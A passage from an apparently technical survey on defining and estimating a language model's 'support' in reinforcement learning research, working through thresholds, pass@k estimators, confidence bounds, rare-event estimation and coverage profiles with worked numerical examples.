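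The criterion still doesn't define "non-negligible". A token's rank alone can't define it, because when the top-ranked token has nearly all the probability, even the second-ranked token may have a probability of one in a million.

### Whole completions

The first edition of *The Invisible Leash* applies the threshold to completions. Wu and colleagues define the empirical support of a model q on a given prompt as

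supp_ε(q) = { y in C : q(y) > ε }

where C is again the set of correct completions and ε is a cutoff such as 10⁻⁴. If a correct completion is at or below ε under the base model and above it under the trained model, they count it as expansion. If it moves the other way, they count it as shrinkage. Completions above ε in both models are preserved, and those above it in neither are out of support.

The definition severely limits how much a support can contain. Because probabilities sum to 1, fewer than 10,000 completions of any prompt can have a probability above 10⁻⁴, and for a reasoning model there are normally none.

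#### How improbable an ordinary solution is

The figures that Wu and colleagues report in the latest edition are enough to show this. Their main base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averages 10,422 tokens per response on five mathematics benchmarks, and its next-token distributions have an average entropy of 0.44. When a model samples from its own distribution, the entropy of each choice equals the average of −log p over the tokens it might choose. The total for a typical response is therefore about

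0.44 × 10,422 ≈ 4,586 nats

where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. Dividing by 2.303 converts this to powers of ten and gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰.

This estimate is rough. It multiplies two averages, although long responses may differ from short ones in entropy. The sampling settings also favoured more likely tokens, so the actual probabilities should be somewhat higher. Wu and colleagues do not give the unit in the table of entropies. Natural logarithms are the usual convention, but if the entropy were in bits, the result would be 10⁻¹³⁸⁰.

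None of this would make the threshold workable. A 10,422-token response has a probability above 10⁻⁴ only if its tokens average less than 0.0009 nats each, about one five-hundredth of the reported 0.44. At 0.44 nats per token, a completion falls below the threshold after 21 tokens.

The same calculation for other models gives the following:

| Model | Entropy per token | Tokens per response | Typical probability |
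|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B (base) | 0.44 | 10,422 | 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰ |
| ProRL-1.5B (trained from it) | 0.52 | 6,479 | 10⁻¹⁴⁶⁰ |
| DeepSeek-14B (base) | 0.33 | 6,755 | 10⁻⁹⁷⁰ |
| AceReason-14B (trained from it) | 0.14 | 8,697 | 10⁻⁵³⁰ |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 0.18 | 1,426 | 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| DAPO-32B (trained from it) | 0.29 | 4,989 | 10⁻⁶³⁰ |

With ε at 10⁻⁴, nearly every response from all six models is out of support, including correct ones. Applied literally, the definition would yield almost no expansion or shrinkage.

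Lowering ε does not help much. A cutoff of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ would admit the typical DeepSeek-1.5B response, but it would also admit 400 tokens of gibberish, which have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁸⁰ if each token has a probability of one in 50,000. Any fixed cutoff favours short texts. DAPO-32B's typical response is hundreds of orders of magnitude less probable than its base model's, mainly because it is more than three times as long, but DAPO-32B's average accuracy is 61%, compared with 43% for the base model.

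#### Typical sets and sets defined by mass

Information theory's standard way to describe a distribution whose individual outcomes are all improbable is the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average −log p per symbol is close to the entropy of the source. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, a typical sequence of 1,000 tosses has about 100 tails and a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹, but there are so many such sequences that together they account for almost all of the probability.

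The single most probable sequence, 1,000 heads, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. It is far more likely than any one typical sequence, but it is not in the typical set because nobody should expect to see it. The typical set therefore describes what samples look like, and unlike a fixed ε, it adjusts for length. But the theorem behind it covers simple sources such as the coin, and a language model's responses vary in both length and entropy, so the typical set is only a guide for language models.

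A related rule adds completions from most to least probable until their probabilities total 1 − ε, which gives the smallest set with that much probability. Here ε is the total probability left out, not a cutoff for each outcome as before. The rule is top-p applied to whole completions, and unlike the typical set, the resulting set includes the most probable sequence.

Nobody could list such a set for a reasoning model, but one can test whether it contains a given completion by drawing 1,000 completions from the model and comparing their probabilities with that of the given completion. If at least 95% of them are more probable, the given completion lies outside the set for ε = 0.05, up to sampling error.

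The trouble with a mass-based rule is that it can discard the outcomes that matter most. Suppose a model answers a question as follows:

- One wrong answer has a probability of 0.62.
- Another wrong answer has a probability of 0.34.
- The correct answer has a probability of 0.01.
- Many rarer wrong answers share the remaining 0.03.

With ε = 0.05, the set contains only the two leading wrong answers, which together have 0.96 of the probability mass, and leaves out the correct answer. Yet the correct answer appears on average once in every 100 samples. A user who draws 100 completions has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and one who draws 1,000 is almost certain to see it.

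A smaller ε would fix this case. Everything outside the set has a total probability of at most ε, so an answer with a probability above ε cannot be outside it. But that guarantee applies to answers. If the model's correct completions are all long, each may be less probable than nearly every wrong one, and the ranking would then put them all last. Together they could have 4% of the probability, and the rule with ε = 0.05 could still exclude all of them.

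#### Reachable sets for short outputs

Thresholds on whole sequences make more sense when the outputs are short. In *BOReFT*, Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) use a language model to search for hidden words of about two tokens and for molecules whose written form takes about 31 tokens. They keep the model's weights fixed and learn a small space of changes to one of its internal activations. Each point b in that space gives a different distribution P_b over outputs, and they search for points whose outputs score well.

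Agarwal and colleagues warn that learning to reproduce the training examples does not guarantee that a new sequence is reachable in this space. Since no softmax probability is zero, "reachable" again needs a threshold. We could count a sequence s as reachable if at least one point b has P_b(s) ≥ c, where c is a chosen confidence level. With c = 0.5, a user who knew the right point would need about two draws to see the sequence, and with c = 0.01 about 100.

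This definition concerns the best of many distributions, so it can include sequences that the unmodified model would hardly ever produce. It also separates failures where the learned space contains no good point, which more searching cannot change, from failures where the search missed one. Agarwal and colleagues draw a similar distinction for scores. When they hid words absent from the training examples, 8 of 15 runs found the exact word within 500 attempts, compared with 3 of 15 for the best competing methods. The words in the seven failed runs may still have been reachable.

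### Answers

In the February 2026 edition, Wu and colleagues treat all reasoning traces that lead to the same verified outcome as one item. The probability to compare with ε is then the sum over those traces:

q(a) = Σ q(y), over all completions y whose final answer is a

Summing the probabilities of all responses that reach the same answer avoids the problem with length. DeepSeek-1.5B's typical response may have a probability of 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰, but on average 54.5% of its responses to the five mathematics benchmarks are correct. The sum also suits users, most of whom do not mind which of many similar derivations they receive.

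Measuring diversity by answer instead of by token can reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model more varied. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question and measured the entropy of the final answers, including wrong answers and unfinished responses. It fell from 1.30 for DeepSeek-1.5B to 0.66 for ProRL-1.5B, which was trained from it. That is equivalent to going from about 3.7 equally likely answers to about 1.9. Over the same training, the entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52. DAPO-32B shows the same pattern.

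Applying the threshold to answers can exclude every correct answer when a question has many of them. For example, one Reasoning Gym task asks for a palindrome, and many strings qualify. If a model always writes a correct palindrome, choosing evenly among 20,000, each has a probability of 0.00005. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the model has no correct answer in its support, although it never fails. Programming tasks have the same problem, because two programs that pass the same tests can differ in almost every line.

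Applying the threshold to answers also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. For prime factorization, Wu and colleagues reduced "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" to its right-hand side and expanded exponents into repeated factors to match the verifier's format, a plain product. Without such rules, different ways of writing one answer would count as separate answers, each with a smaller probability to compare with ε, and the size of the support would partly depend on formatting.

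The February edition made this change only in part. Its formula still applies the threshold to an individual completion y, and the instruction to group completions by outcome appears in a separate sentence. Its main table is presented as a classification of completions, but the mathematics counts for the first version of ProRL (1,355 preserved, 5 gained, 56 lost and 131 out of support) add up to 1,547, the number of questions in the six benchmarks.

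### Questions

The latest edition brings the definition into line with that count. Wu and colleagues now apply the threshold to a question's success probability. If this is s(x) for question x, the accessible set is

A_ε = { x : s(x) > ε }

Expansion now means that a question enters this set after training, and shrinkage means that one leaves it.

Adding up the probabilities of all the completions that pass solves the palindrome problem, because the total doesn't depend on how many correct answers share it. The definition also makes s depend on the decoding protocol, so zeros from truncation are part of what the experiment measures. Changing the temperature or top-p can therefore move a question into or out of the set without any training.

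Nobody observes s directly. The experiments count a question as solved if at least one of n completions passes, so the set of solved questions varies from run to run, and how that set relates to a particular ε depends on n.

#### A new method for an old question

The drawback of this repair is that the definition does not depend on how a model solves a question. Suppose that a base model solves a counting problem by listing cases and succeeds with probability 0.2. An algebraic method always works, but it begins with three token choices that the base model makes with probability 0.005 each, so the model starts this method about once in eight million attempts. After training, it makes each choice with probability 0.8 and uses the algebraic method in 51% of its attempts. It still lists cases successfully in another 30%.

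With ε = 10⁻⁴, the verdict depends on the level:

| What the threshold applies to | Base model | Trained model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unusual token | 0.005 | 0.8 | Already in the support |
| Any one long completion | Far below 10⁻⁴ | Far below 10⁻⁴ | Outside both supports |
| All completions that use algebra | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.51 | Expansion |
| The question (or its one correct answer) | 0.2 | 0.81 | Preserved |

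Only the third row captures the change that most people would call learning a new method, and none of the three editions defines support that way. Doing so would require sorting completions by method, which a verifier that checks only the final answer cannot help with. The sorting would also require judgment, since two derivations can share most of their steps.

A table that counts solved questions cannot test the claim Wu and colleagues made in February, that models trained with RLVR "cannot discover reasoning patterns beyond the base model's effective reach". A trained model could replace all its methods and still appear in the table as pure preservation if it solved the same questions. The latest version of their paper is more careful and refers to gaining and losing access to verified solutions.

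Counting questions also leaves little room for gains on benchmarks that the base model mostly solves already. In the ProRL comparison on mathematics, the base model solved 1,411 of the 1,547 questions at least once in 8,192 attempts. The trained model lost 56 of these (4.0%) and gained 5 of the 136 that the base model had not solved (3.7%). Losses therefore outnumbered gains by 11 to 1, even though the two rates were similar. On the other benchmarks, the rates differed more, at 9.3% for losses and 4.4% for gains.

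## Support defined by a number of samples

One can fix a number of completions n instead of a threshold, and count a question as supported if the model solves it at least once in n attempts. Wu and colleagues measure support this way in their experiments. Unlike a bare ε, n has a practical meaning because it corresponds to how many completions a user or laboratory can draw.

### The threshold that a budget implies

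By the pass@k formula, the chance that a model solves a question with success probability s at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

This chance rises gradually with s. With a budget of 8,192 completions, a model has a 5% chance of solving a question when s is 0.0000063, a 50% chance when s is 0.000085 and a 95% chance when s is 0.00037. Either result is therefore quite possible across a 58-fold range of s, whereas a threshold on s would put every question clearly on one side or the other.

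A budget defines a fixed set only when paired with a required confidence c. A question then belongs to the support if 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ is at least c. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, uses a definition of this form for search by AI systems in general, calling a candidate effectively reachable if the system visits it with probability at least α within a budget T.

Solving the condition for s turns the budget back into a threshold:

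ε = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

Someone who will draw 100 completions and wants a 95% chance of at least one correct one needs s to be at least 0.03. With 8,192 completions, the threshold is 0.00037 for a 95% chance and 0.000085 for a 50% chance. A budget therefore still requires a threshold, but people can set it by deciding how many attempts somebody will make and how sure of success they want to be, which they can debate more sensibly than an arbitrary number.

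### Estimating pass@k from one batch

Researchers usually draw one batch of n completions per question and use it to estimate pass@k for every k up to n. If m of the n completions pass, the standard estimate for that question is

pass@k ≈ 1 − choose(n − m, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k completions that contain no success. Suppose that 2 of 10 completions pass and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five completions from ten and 56 ways to pick five from the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

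The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many batches equals the true pass@k. Any k completions from the batch are independent draws, so they contain a success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Averaging over all such groups leaves the expected value unchanged.

Putting the observed success rate into the formula, which gives 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ, underestimates pass@k on average. In the example, this shortcut gives 0.67 instead of 0.78. With s = 0.5, for instance, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Over all possible batches of three completions, the standard estimate averages exactly 0.75 and the shortcut averages 0.67.

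When k equals n, the standard estimate for a question can only be 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues report a pass@8192 of 80.0% for their 1.5-billion-parameter base model on AIME 2025, meaning that the model solved 24 of the 30 questions at least once. A question it solved once in 8,192 attempts counts as much as one it solved every time. For pass@1024, that single success would give the question an estimate of only 0.125. Estimates at the end of a pass@k curve are therefore the most affected by chance.

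### What zero successes rule out

If all n completions fail, s is probably small, and a short calculation shows how small. Let u be the success probability at which n failures in a row would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For any success probability s above u, n failures in a row would be even less likely, so u is a 95% upper bound on s. When n is large, u is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

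| Completions, all failures | 95% upper bound on s | The bound as a success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0116 | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 1 in 342 |
| 2,048 | 0.0015 | 1 in 684 |
| 8,192 | 0.00037 | 1 in 2,735 |
| 16,384 | 0.00018 | 1 in 5,470 |
| 29,956 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

Wu and colleagues used all but the last of these budgets. They drew 256 completions per question when they compared checkpoints during training, 1,024 or 2,048 on most subjects outside mathematics, up to 8,192 on mathematics, and up to 16,384 on one Reasoning Gym task.

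In the first edition, Wu and colleagues suggested 0.0001 as an example of ε. They also wrote that ε should be the lowest probability at which a correct completion would appear within k samples. In an appendix, they calculated this as 0.00037 for the mathematics experiments, nearly four times the suggested value. Ruling out a success probability of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 samples without a success.

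The bound u applies to a single question picked before sampling. Across a benchmark of 1,547 questions, the model is likely to fail every attempt at a few questions whose success probability is above u, just by chance. For the bound to hold for all 1,547 at once with 95% confidence, it has to rise from 0.00037 to about 0.0013.

It is also invalid to pool failures across questions that were selected because the model failed on them. In the ProRL comparison, the base model failed all 8,192 attempts on each of 136 mathematics questions, for a total of 1.1 million failures. Applying the formula to that total would put the average success probability below 0.0000027. But if the benchmark had contained 205 questions with a success probability of 0.00005 each, the model would have failed every attempt on about 136 of them, and the success probability on those questions would still be almost 19 times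 the pooled bound.

A single success is also weak evidence. One success in 8,192 attempts gives a 95% lower bound on s of 0.0000063 and a 95% upper bound of 0.00058. A question with s = 0.0001 could easily have either no successes or one in that many attempts, but it would count as inside the measured support only if it had one.

### Two identical models can appear to differ

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that membership in their measured support varies between repeated draws, especially where successes are rare. One can find the size of this effect by comparing a model with an exact copy of itself.

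If a question has s = 1/n, each copy solves it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 63% for large n. The chance that only the second copy solves it is 0.63 × 0.37, or about 23%, and the chance that only the first does is the same. If the first copy stands for the base model and the second for the trained one, about 23% of such questions look like expansion and another 23% look like shrinkage, even though no training took place.

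| Success probability | Chance that one copy solves it | Chance of apparent expansion | Chance of apparent shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/n | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1/n | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 1/n | 63% | 23% | 23% |
| 3/n | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 10/n | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A larger budget does not get rid of this band. It moves the band to lower probabilities, where different questions are now borderline.

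The effect may account for some of the turnover that Wu and colleagues report. On a LiveBench language task of 50 questions, a 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained successor each solved 12, but only 10 were the same. Wu and colleagues cite this as a case where a stable total hides changes in which questions a model can solve. But two identical models would also show two gains and two losses on average if nine of the questions each had a success probability near 1/n.

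However, this noise alone cannot produce a systematic net loss, because the expected numbers of gains and losses are equal for identical models, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. The split can still be uneven in any one comparison. If each difference were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, 12 or more losses out of 20 differences would occur 25% of the time, while a split like ProRL's 56 to 5 on mathematics would occur about three times in a trillion. Noise equalizes the expected counts of losses and gains, not their rates, so ProRL's similar loss and gain rates do not suggest that its result is due to chance.

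Noise also lowers the measured retention, which is the share of the base model's solved questions that the trained model also solves. Wu and colleagues give this statistic a maximum of 1, meaning no observed shrinkage, but identical models would score 0.63 on questions that all had s = 1/n. A fairer comparison is with the retention between two independent batches from the base model, which requires twice as many samples from that model.

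Counting successes on an individual question helps show how easily chance could explain a difference between two models. If the models have the same success probability and draw the same number of samples, each success is equally likely to come from either model. Given five successes in total, the probability that all five come from the trained model is then 1 in 32. Given only one success, the probability that it comes from the trained model is 1 in 2, yet this result counts as expansion in a table that records only whether each model succeeded at least once.

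### Estimating probabilities below the budget

Some methods try to estimate success probabilities that are too low to measure with the available samples. They all use an assumption in place of the missing observations.

#### Extending the pass@k curve

The simplest approach is to plot the share of questions solved against k and extrapolate. Such a curve can be regular. For example, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hughes and colleagues in which the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts.

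But how the curve continues depends on the success probabilities of the questions not yet solved, which are hard to infer from the observed part. Two models might both easily solve 900 of 1,000 questions, while their success probability on each of the other 100 is one in a million for the first model and one in a billion for the second. After 8,192 completions per question, the expected number of hard questions solved is 0.8 for the first model and 0.0008 for the second, so both curves look flat at 900. After ten million completions per question, the first model has solved practically all 1,000 and the second about 901.

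Real curves can mislead in the same way. On a Reasoning Gym task about dice, the base model of Wu and colleagues solved 48% of questions with 1,024 completions and 54% with 2,048. Continuing at six points per doubling would give 66% at 8,192, but the model solved 86% at 4,096 and 100% at 8,192. With a fixed sampling procedure, the expected curve cannot accelerate this way. A model tends to solve the easier questions first, so each additional completion should solve a smaller fraction of the questions still unsolved. Chance or some difference between batches must have contributed, and either would make a forecast fitted to the early points unreliable.

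#### Searching for the rare event and correcting for the search

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, and reduces the weight of each draw to compensate. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million. If a new distribution makes every case of it 100,000 times more likely, it turns up in a tenth of the draws. Each occurrence then counts as 1/100,000, so the average is still one in a million, but estimating it takes a few hundred draws instead of millions.

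Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on small models with one, two and four layers. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Fang Wu of *The Invisible Leash*.) The models always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came from the inputs, which were drawn from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

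Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that favoured the target token. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so n real samples yield n² synthetic ones. The other fits a normal distribution to the gap between logits. Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The normal fit was the least accurate of the four and barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token.

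Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its ratio to the true value, using a loss that is larger for underestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Because many raw estimates were exactly zero, for which the loss is undefined, they fitted a correction to each method's output before scoring it.

A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), criticizes both approaches. For the rarest targets, the search often finds no input that works, so the estimate falls to zero. The independence assumption mostly leads to overestimates of rare events, because uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other. The paper's own method expresses a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. If a system reaches each of six successive score levels one time in ten, given that it reached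 the level before, its probability of reaching the last level is one in a million, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each step. The method needs intermediate scores, which a pass-or-fail verifier doesn't provide. A programming task with many tests might provide them, if the number of tests passed is a fair measure of progress.

These experiments concern random inputs, whereas the support question concerns random completions for a fixed prompt. Importance sampling carries over in principle, with the trained model as the source of draws:

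s_base = average of R(y) × q(y)/π(y), over completions y from the trained model

where R(y) is the verifier's score, and q and π are the probabilities under the base and trained models. Suppose the base model uses a successful method one time in a million, the trained model uses it half the time, and no other method works. If the ratio q/π is the same for all completions that use the method, it is two in a million. A hundred draws from the trained model then give about 50 successes and an estimate of about one in a million. Direct sampling would need three million draws for a 95% chance of a single success.

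The ratio is a product over thousands of tokens, so it varies enormously between completions. If its natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, a modest value for a long response, a reliable estimate requires tens of billions of draws, far more than direct sampling requires. With fewer draws, the estimate will usually be too low, because a few completions with very large ratios account for most of the true average and a small sample is likely to miss them. Top-p sampling from the trained model makes this worse by excluding some completions altogether.

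#### Forecasting from the highest probabilities seen so far

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict from a small test whether a model would ever do something harmful across a much larger number of prompts. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a sampled output shows the harmful behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. It is defined like a success probability, but for harmful outputs instead of correct ones.

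Their method uses only the most dangerous prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. They fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n. As an invented example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Using natural logarithms, −log Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 6.1, so the method forecasts a probability of at least 0.002 for the top 0.01% of prompts. One more multiplication gives 0.017 for the top 0.001%.

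This form has some basis in extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They compare their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, not just the extreme ones. The average errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

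| Quantity forecast for dangerous chemical and biological instructions | Error with the Gumbel method | Error with the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The log-normal method underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

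Most of these tests used the exact probability of one specified output or keyword, which a model can compute without sampling. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled outputs and counted how many contained a keyword. This test included only substances for which a model's worst test prompt gave a probability below 0.5, and the average error was 0.17. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 were right 75% of the time.

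The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten highest values already show the shape of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues checked it up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. It extrapolates over prompts, not over completions of a single prompt, so it does not address the question about a base model's support. It could estimate how likely the best of 100,000 rewordings is to produce a solution, but it cannot be applied to one fixed question with 8,192 failures, because there are no values to fit.

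### How research on memorized text handles the same problem

Researchers who study whether language models leak their training data have faced a similar choice of definition. In the older test, they give a model the start of a training passage, take the most probable token at every step, and check whether the output matches the rest. This yes-or-no test can miss passages that the model would often reproduce under ordinary sampling.

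*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, picks the most probable token at each step, it produces a slightly altered version of the text, so the passage fails the test. Yet sampling from the model produces the exact text with probability 0.143, or about one time in seven.

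In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed probabilistic extraction, which uses this probability directly. It can be expressed as a number of attempts n and a confidence level c. If the model produces the target passage with probability p, the passage is extractable when

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ c

This is the same condition as for a question with success probability p. Cooper and colleagues use a fixed minimum of p = 0.001, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, or 95% in about 3,000.

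The minimum is easier to justify for memorized text than for correct answers. To reproduce a particular 50-token continuation with probability 0.001, a model has to give its tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.87, which is hard to explain unless the model has learned the passage. A model can reach the same probability of answering a short question correctly by guessing.

The probability p of one exact text is also easier to measure. A single run of the model over the text gives every token's probability, and p is their product, so no sampling is needed, however small p is. The probability of answering a question correctly can't be computed this way, because it is a sum over all the completions that pass.

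A copy with one or two changed words raises much the same privacy and copyright concerns as an exact copy. Cooper and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the target. Three versions of the *Gatsby* passage have a combined probability of 0.358, two and a half times that of the exact text. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two positions, which is too many to check individually.

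Sampling is the obvious alternative, and Cooper and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes. If near-copies have a total probability of 0.01, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the total probability takes many more samples than detecting a near-copy. If the total is 0.001, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-copy, but only three are expected, so the estimate has a relative standard error of nearly 60%. A reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples, which reduce the error to about 10%.

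Their faster method is a version of beam search that takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. At each step it extends the 20 most probable partial continuations by their 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the best 20 results. At the last step it keeps all of the extensions, up to 800 continuations with known probabilities, and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the target. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability of near-copies, because it leaves some out but includes nothing else. On one *Gatsby* passage with a near-copy probability of about 0.01, the bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

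This kind of lower bound would complement the upper bound from zero successes. It could work for questions with answers of a few tokens, with the verifier deciding which continuations' probabilities to add up. But it depends on a small number of continuations having most of the relevant probability, as they do when a model has memorized a passage. A reasoning model's probability of success is spread over a vast number of long responses. If a typical response has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰, as for DeepSeek-1.5B, adding up the probabilities of 800 of them gives a lower bound of practically zero, even for a question the model usually gets right.

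## Support defined by comparison with a target distribution

It is hard to tell from a probability of 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰ whether a model can produce a long response, because a much better model might give that response a similar probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is more informative. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) base a definition on this ratio to explain why a model that predicts text better is not always a better starting point for reinforcement learning or repeated sampling.

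### The coverage profile

The definition needs a target distribution T, which could be the training data, a stronger model or an ideal solver. Let q be the base model. Draw a question at random and then a response y from T. The coverage profile is the probability that y is at least N times likelier under the target than under the base model:

Cov_N(T ‖ q) = P[ T(y) / q(y) ≥ N ]

Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage, because it is the share of the target that the base model misses. The value never rises as N grows. With finite logits every ratio is finite, so any single response is covered once N is large enough. The definition therefore still depends on the choice of N, but N corresponds roughly to a number of samples.

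Suppose a target gives probability 0.5 to each of two answers, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.0001. The ratios of target to base probability are 5 and 5,000, so half of the target's probability is uncovered at N = 10 and none is uncovered at N = 10,000.

Other measures reduce the ratios to one number. The average ratio under the target is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,502.5, and almost all of it comes from the rare answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, which reduces the rare answer's influence but doesn't remove it. The table shows what happens if the base model's probability for the rare answer drops further.

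| Measure | Rare answer at 10⁻⁴ | Rare answer at 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Share uncovered at N = 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share uncovered at N = 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average ratio | 2,502.5 | 25 million |
| Largest ratio | 5,000 | 50 million |
| KL divergence | 5.1 | 9.7 |

The two base models are equally good for someone who will draw ten samples, but only the first row reflects that. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an outcome with probability 0.001 never appears in a training set. A model fitted to the observed frequencies gives that outcome probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite even though the model misses only a thousandth of the target's probability.

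### What coverage guarantees for best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. With a pass-or-fail verifier, its average reward is pass@N. Chen and colleagues describe good coverage as necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. Their proof that it is sufficient holds for every reward, but their proof that it is necessary holds only for a worst-case reward.

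For sufficiency, suppose that Cov_M is at most ½ for some M, and that

N ≥ 2M log(1/ε)

Then, for any reward between 0 and 1, the average reward of best-of-N is at most Cov_M + ε below the target's. The proof uses a lemma from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025).

We can recover the constants for a single question by imagining a filter on the draws. The filter discards any response with a ratio of M or more and keeps each other response with probability T(y)/(M × q(y)). It therefore keeps each draw with probability (1 − Cov_M)/M, which is at least 1/(2M), and the kept draws follow the covered part of the target. With N draws, the chance that it keeps none is at most ε. Best-of-N returns a response at least as good as any kept draw, so it loses at most ε from the case where no draw is kept and at most Cov_M from the uncovered part of the target.

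In the two-answer example, Cov_M is zero at M = 10,000, so about 92,000 draws bring best-of-N within 0.01 of the target, whichever answers the verifier accepts.

The necessity result is that, for any base model, target and N of at least 2, there is a verifier for which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. This verifier accepts exactly those responses that are at least 2N times as likely under the target as under the base model. If the target produces one of them with probability t, the base model does so with probability at most t/(2N) per draw and at most t/2 in N draws.

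With N = 50 in the example, the worst-case verifier accepts only the rare answer, so the target passes half the time and best-of-50 passes 0.5% of the time. If the verifier also accepts the common answer, best-of-50 passes 99.5% of the time, although the coverage profile is the same. Poor coverage therefore guarantees failure on some task, but that task may not be relevant in practice.

### When the target is the base model's own correct responses

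One choice of target turns the coverage profile into the threshold on success probability that Wu and colleagues use in the latest edition of *The Invisible Leash*. Let s be the base model's success probability on a question, and let the target be the base model conditioned on giving a correct response. Each correct response then has probability q(y)/s under the target, so its ratio is

T(y)/q(y) = (q(y)/s) / q(y) = 1/s

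All correct responses to the question have the same ratio, however long or rare they are, so the question is entirely covered if s is above 1/N and entirely uncovered otherwise. Over a benchmark, Cov_N is the share of questions with a success probability of 1/N or less. The accessible set A_ε contains the questions covered at N = 1/ε, so a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to N = 10,000.

This target is also the limit of the reweighted optimum as the penalty for leaving the base model approaches zero. Of all distributions confined to the same set of outputs, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. This follows from a standard identity used in *Expanding the Decision Space of Pretrained Models through Structured Re-Decoding* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper on molecules and proteins. Conditioning a model on a set of outputs gives the minimum divergence, which equals −log of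 the model's probability of the set. For a question with s = 0.01, this minimum is 4.6.

Every other target that always answers correctly has a higher divergence and a largest ratio above 1/s. A threshold on success probability therefore compares the base model with the always-correct target closest to it.

### Coverage coefficients and the cost of search

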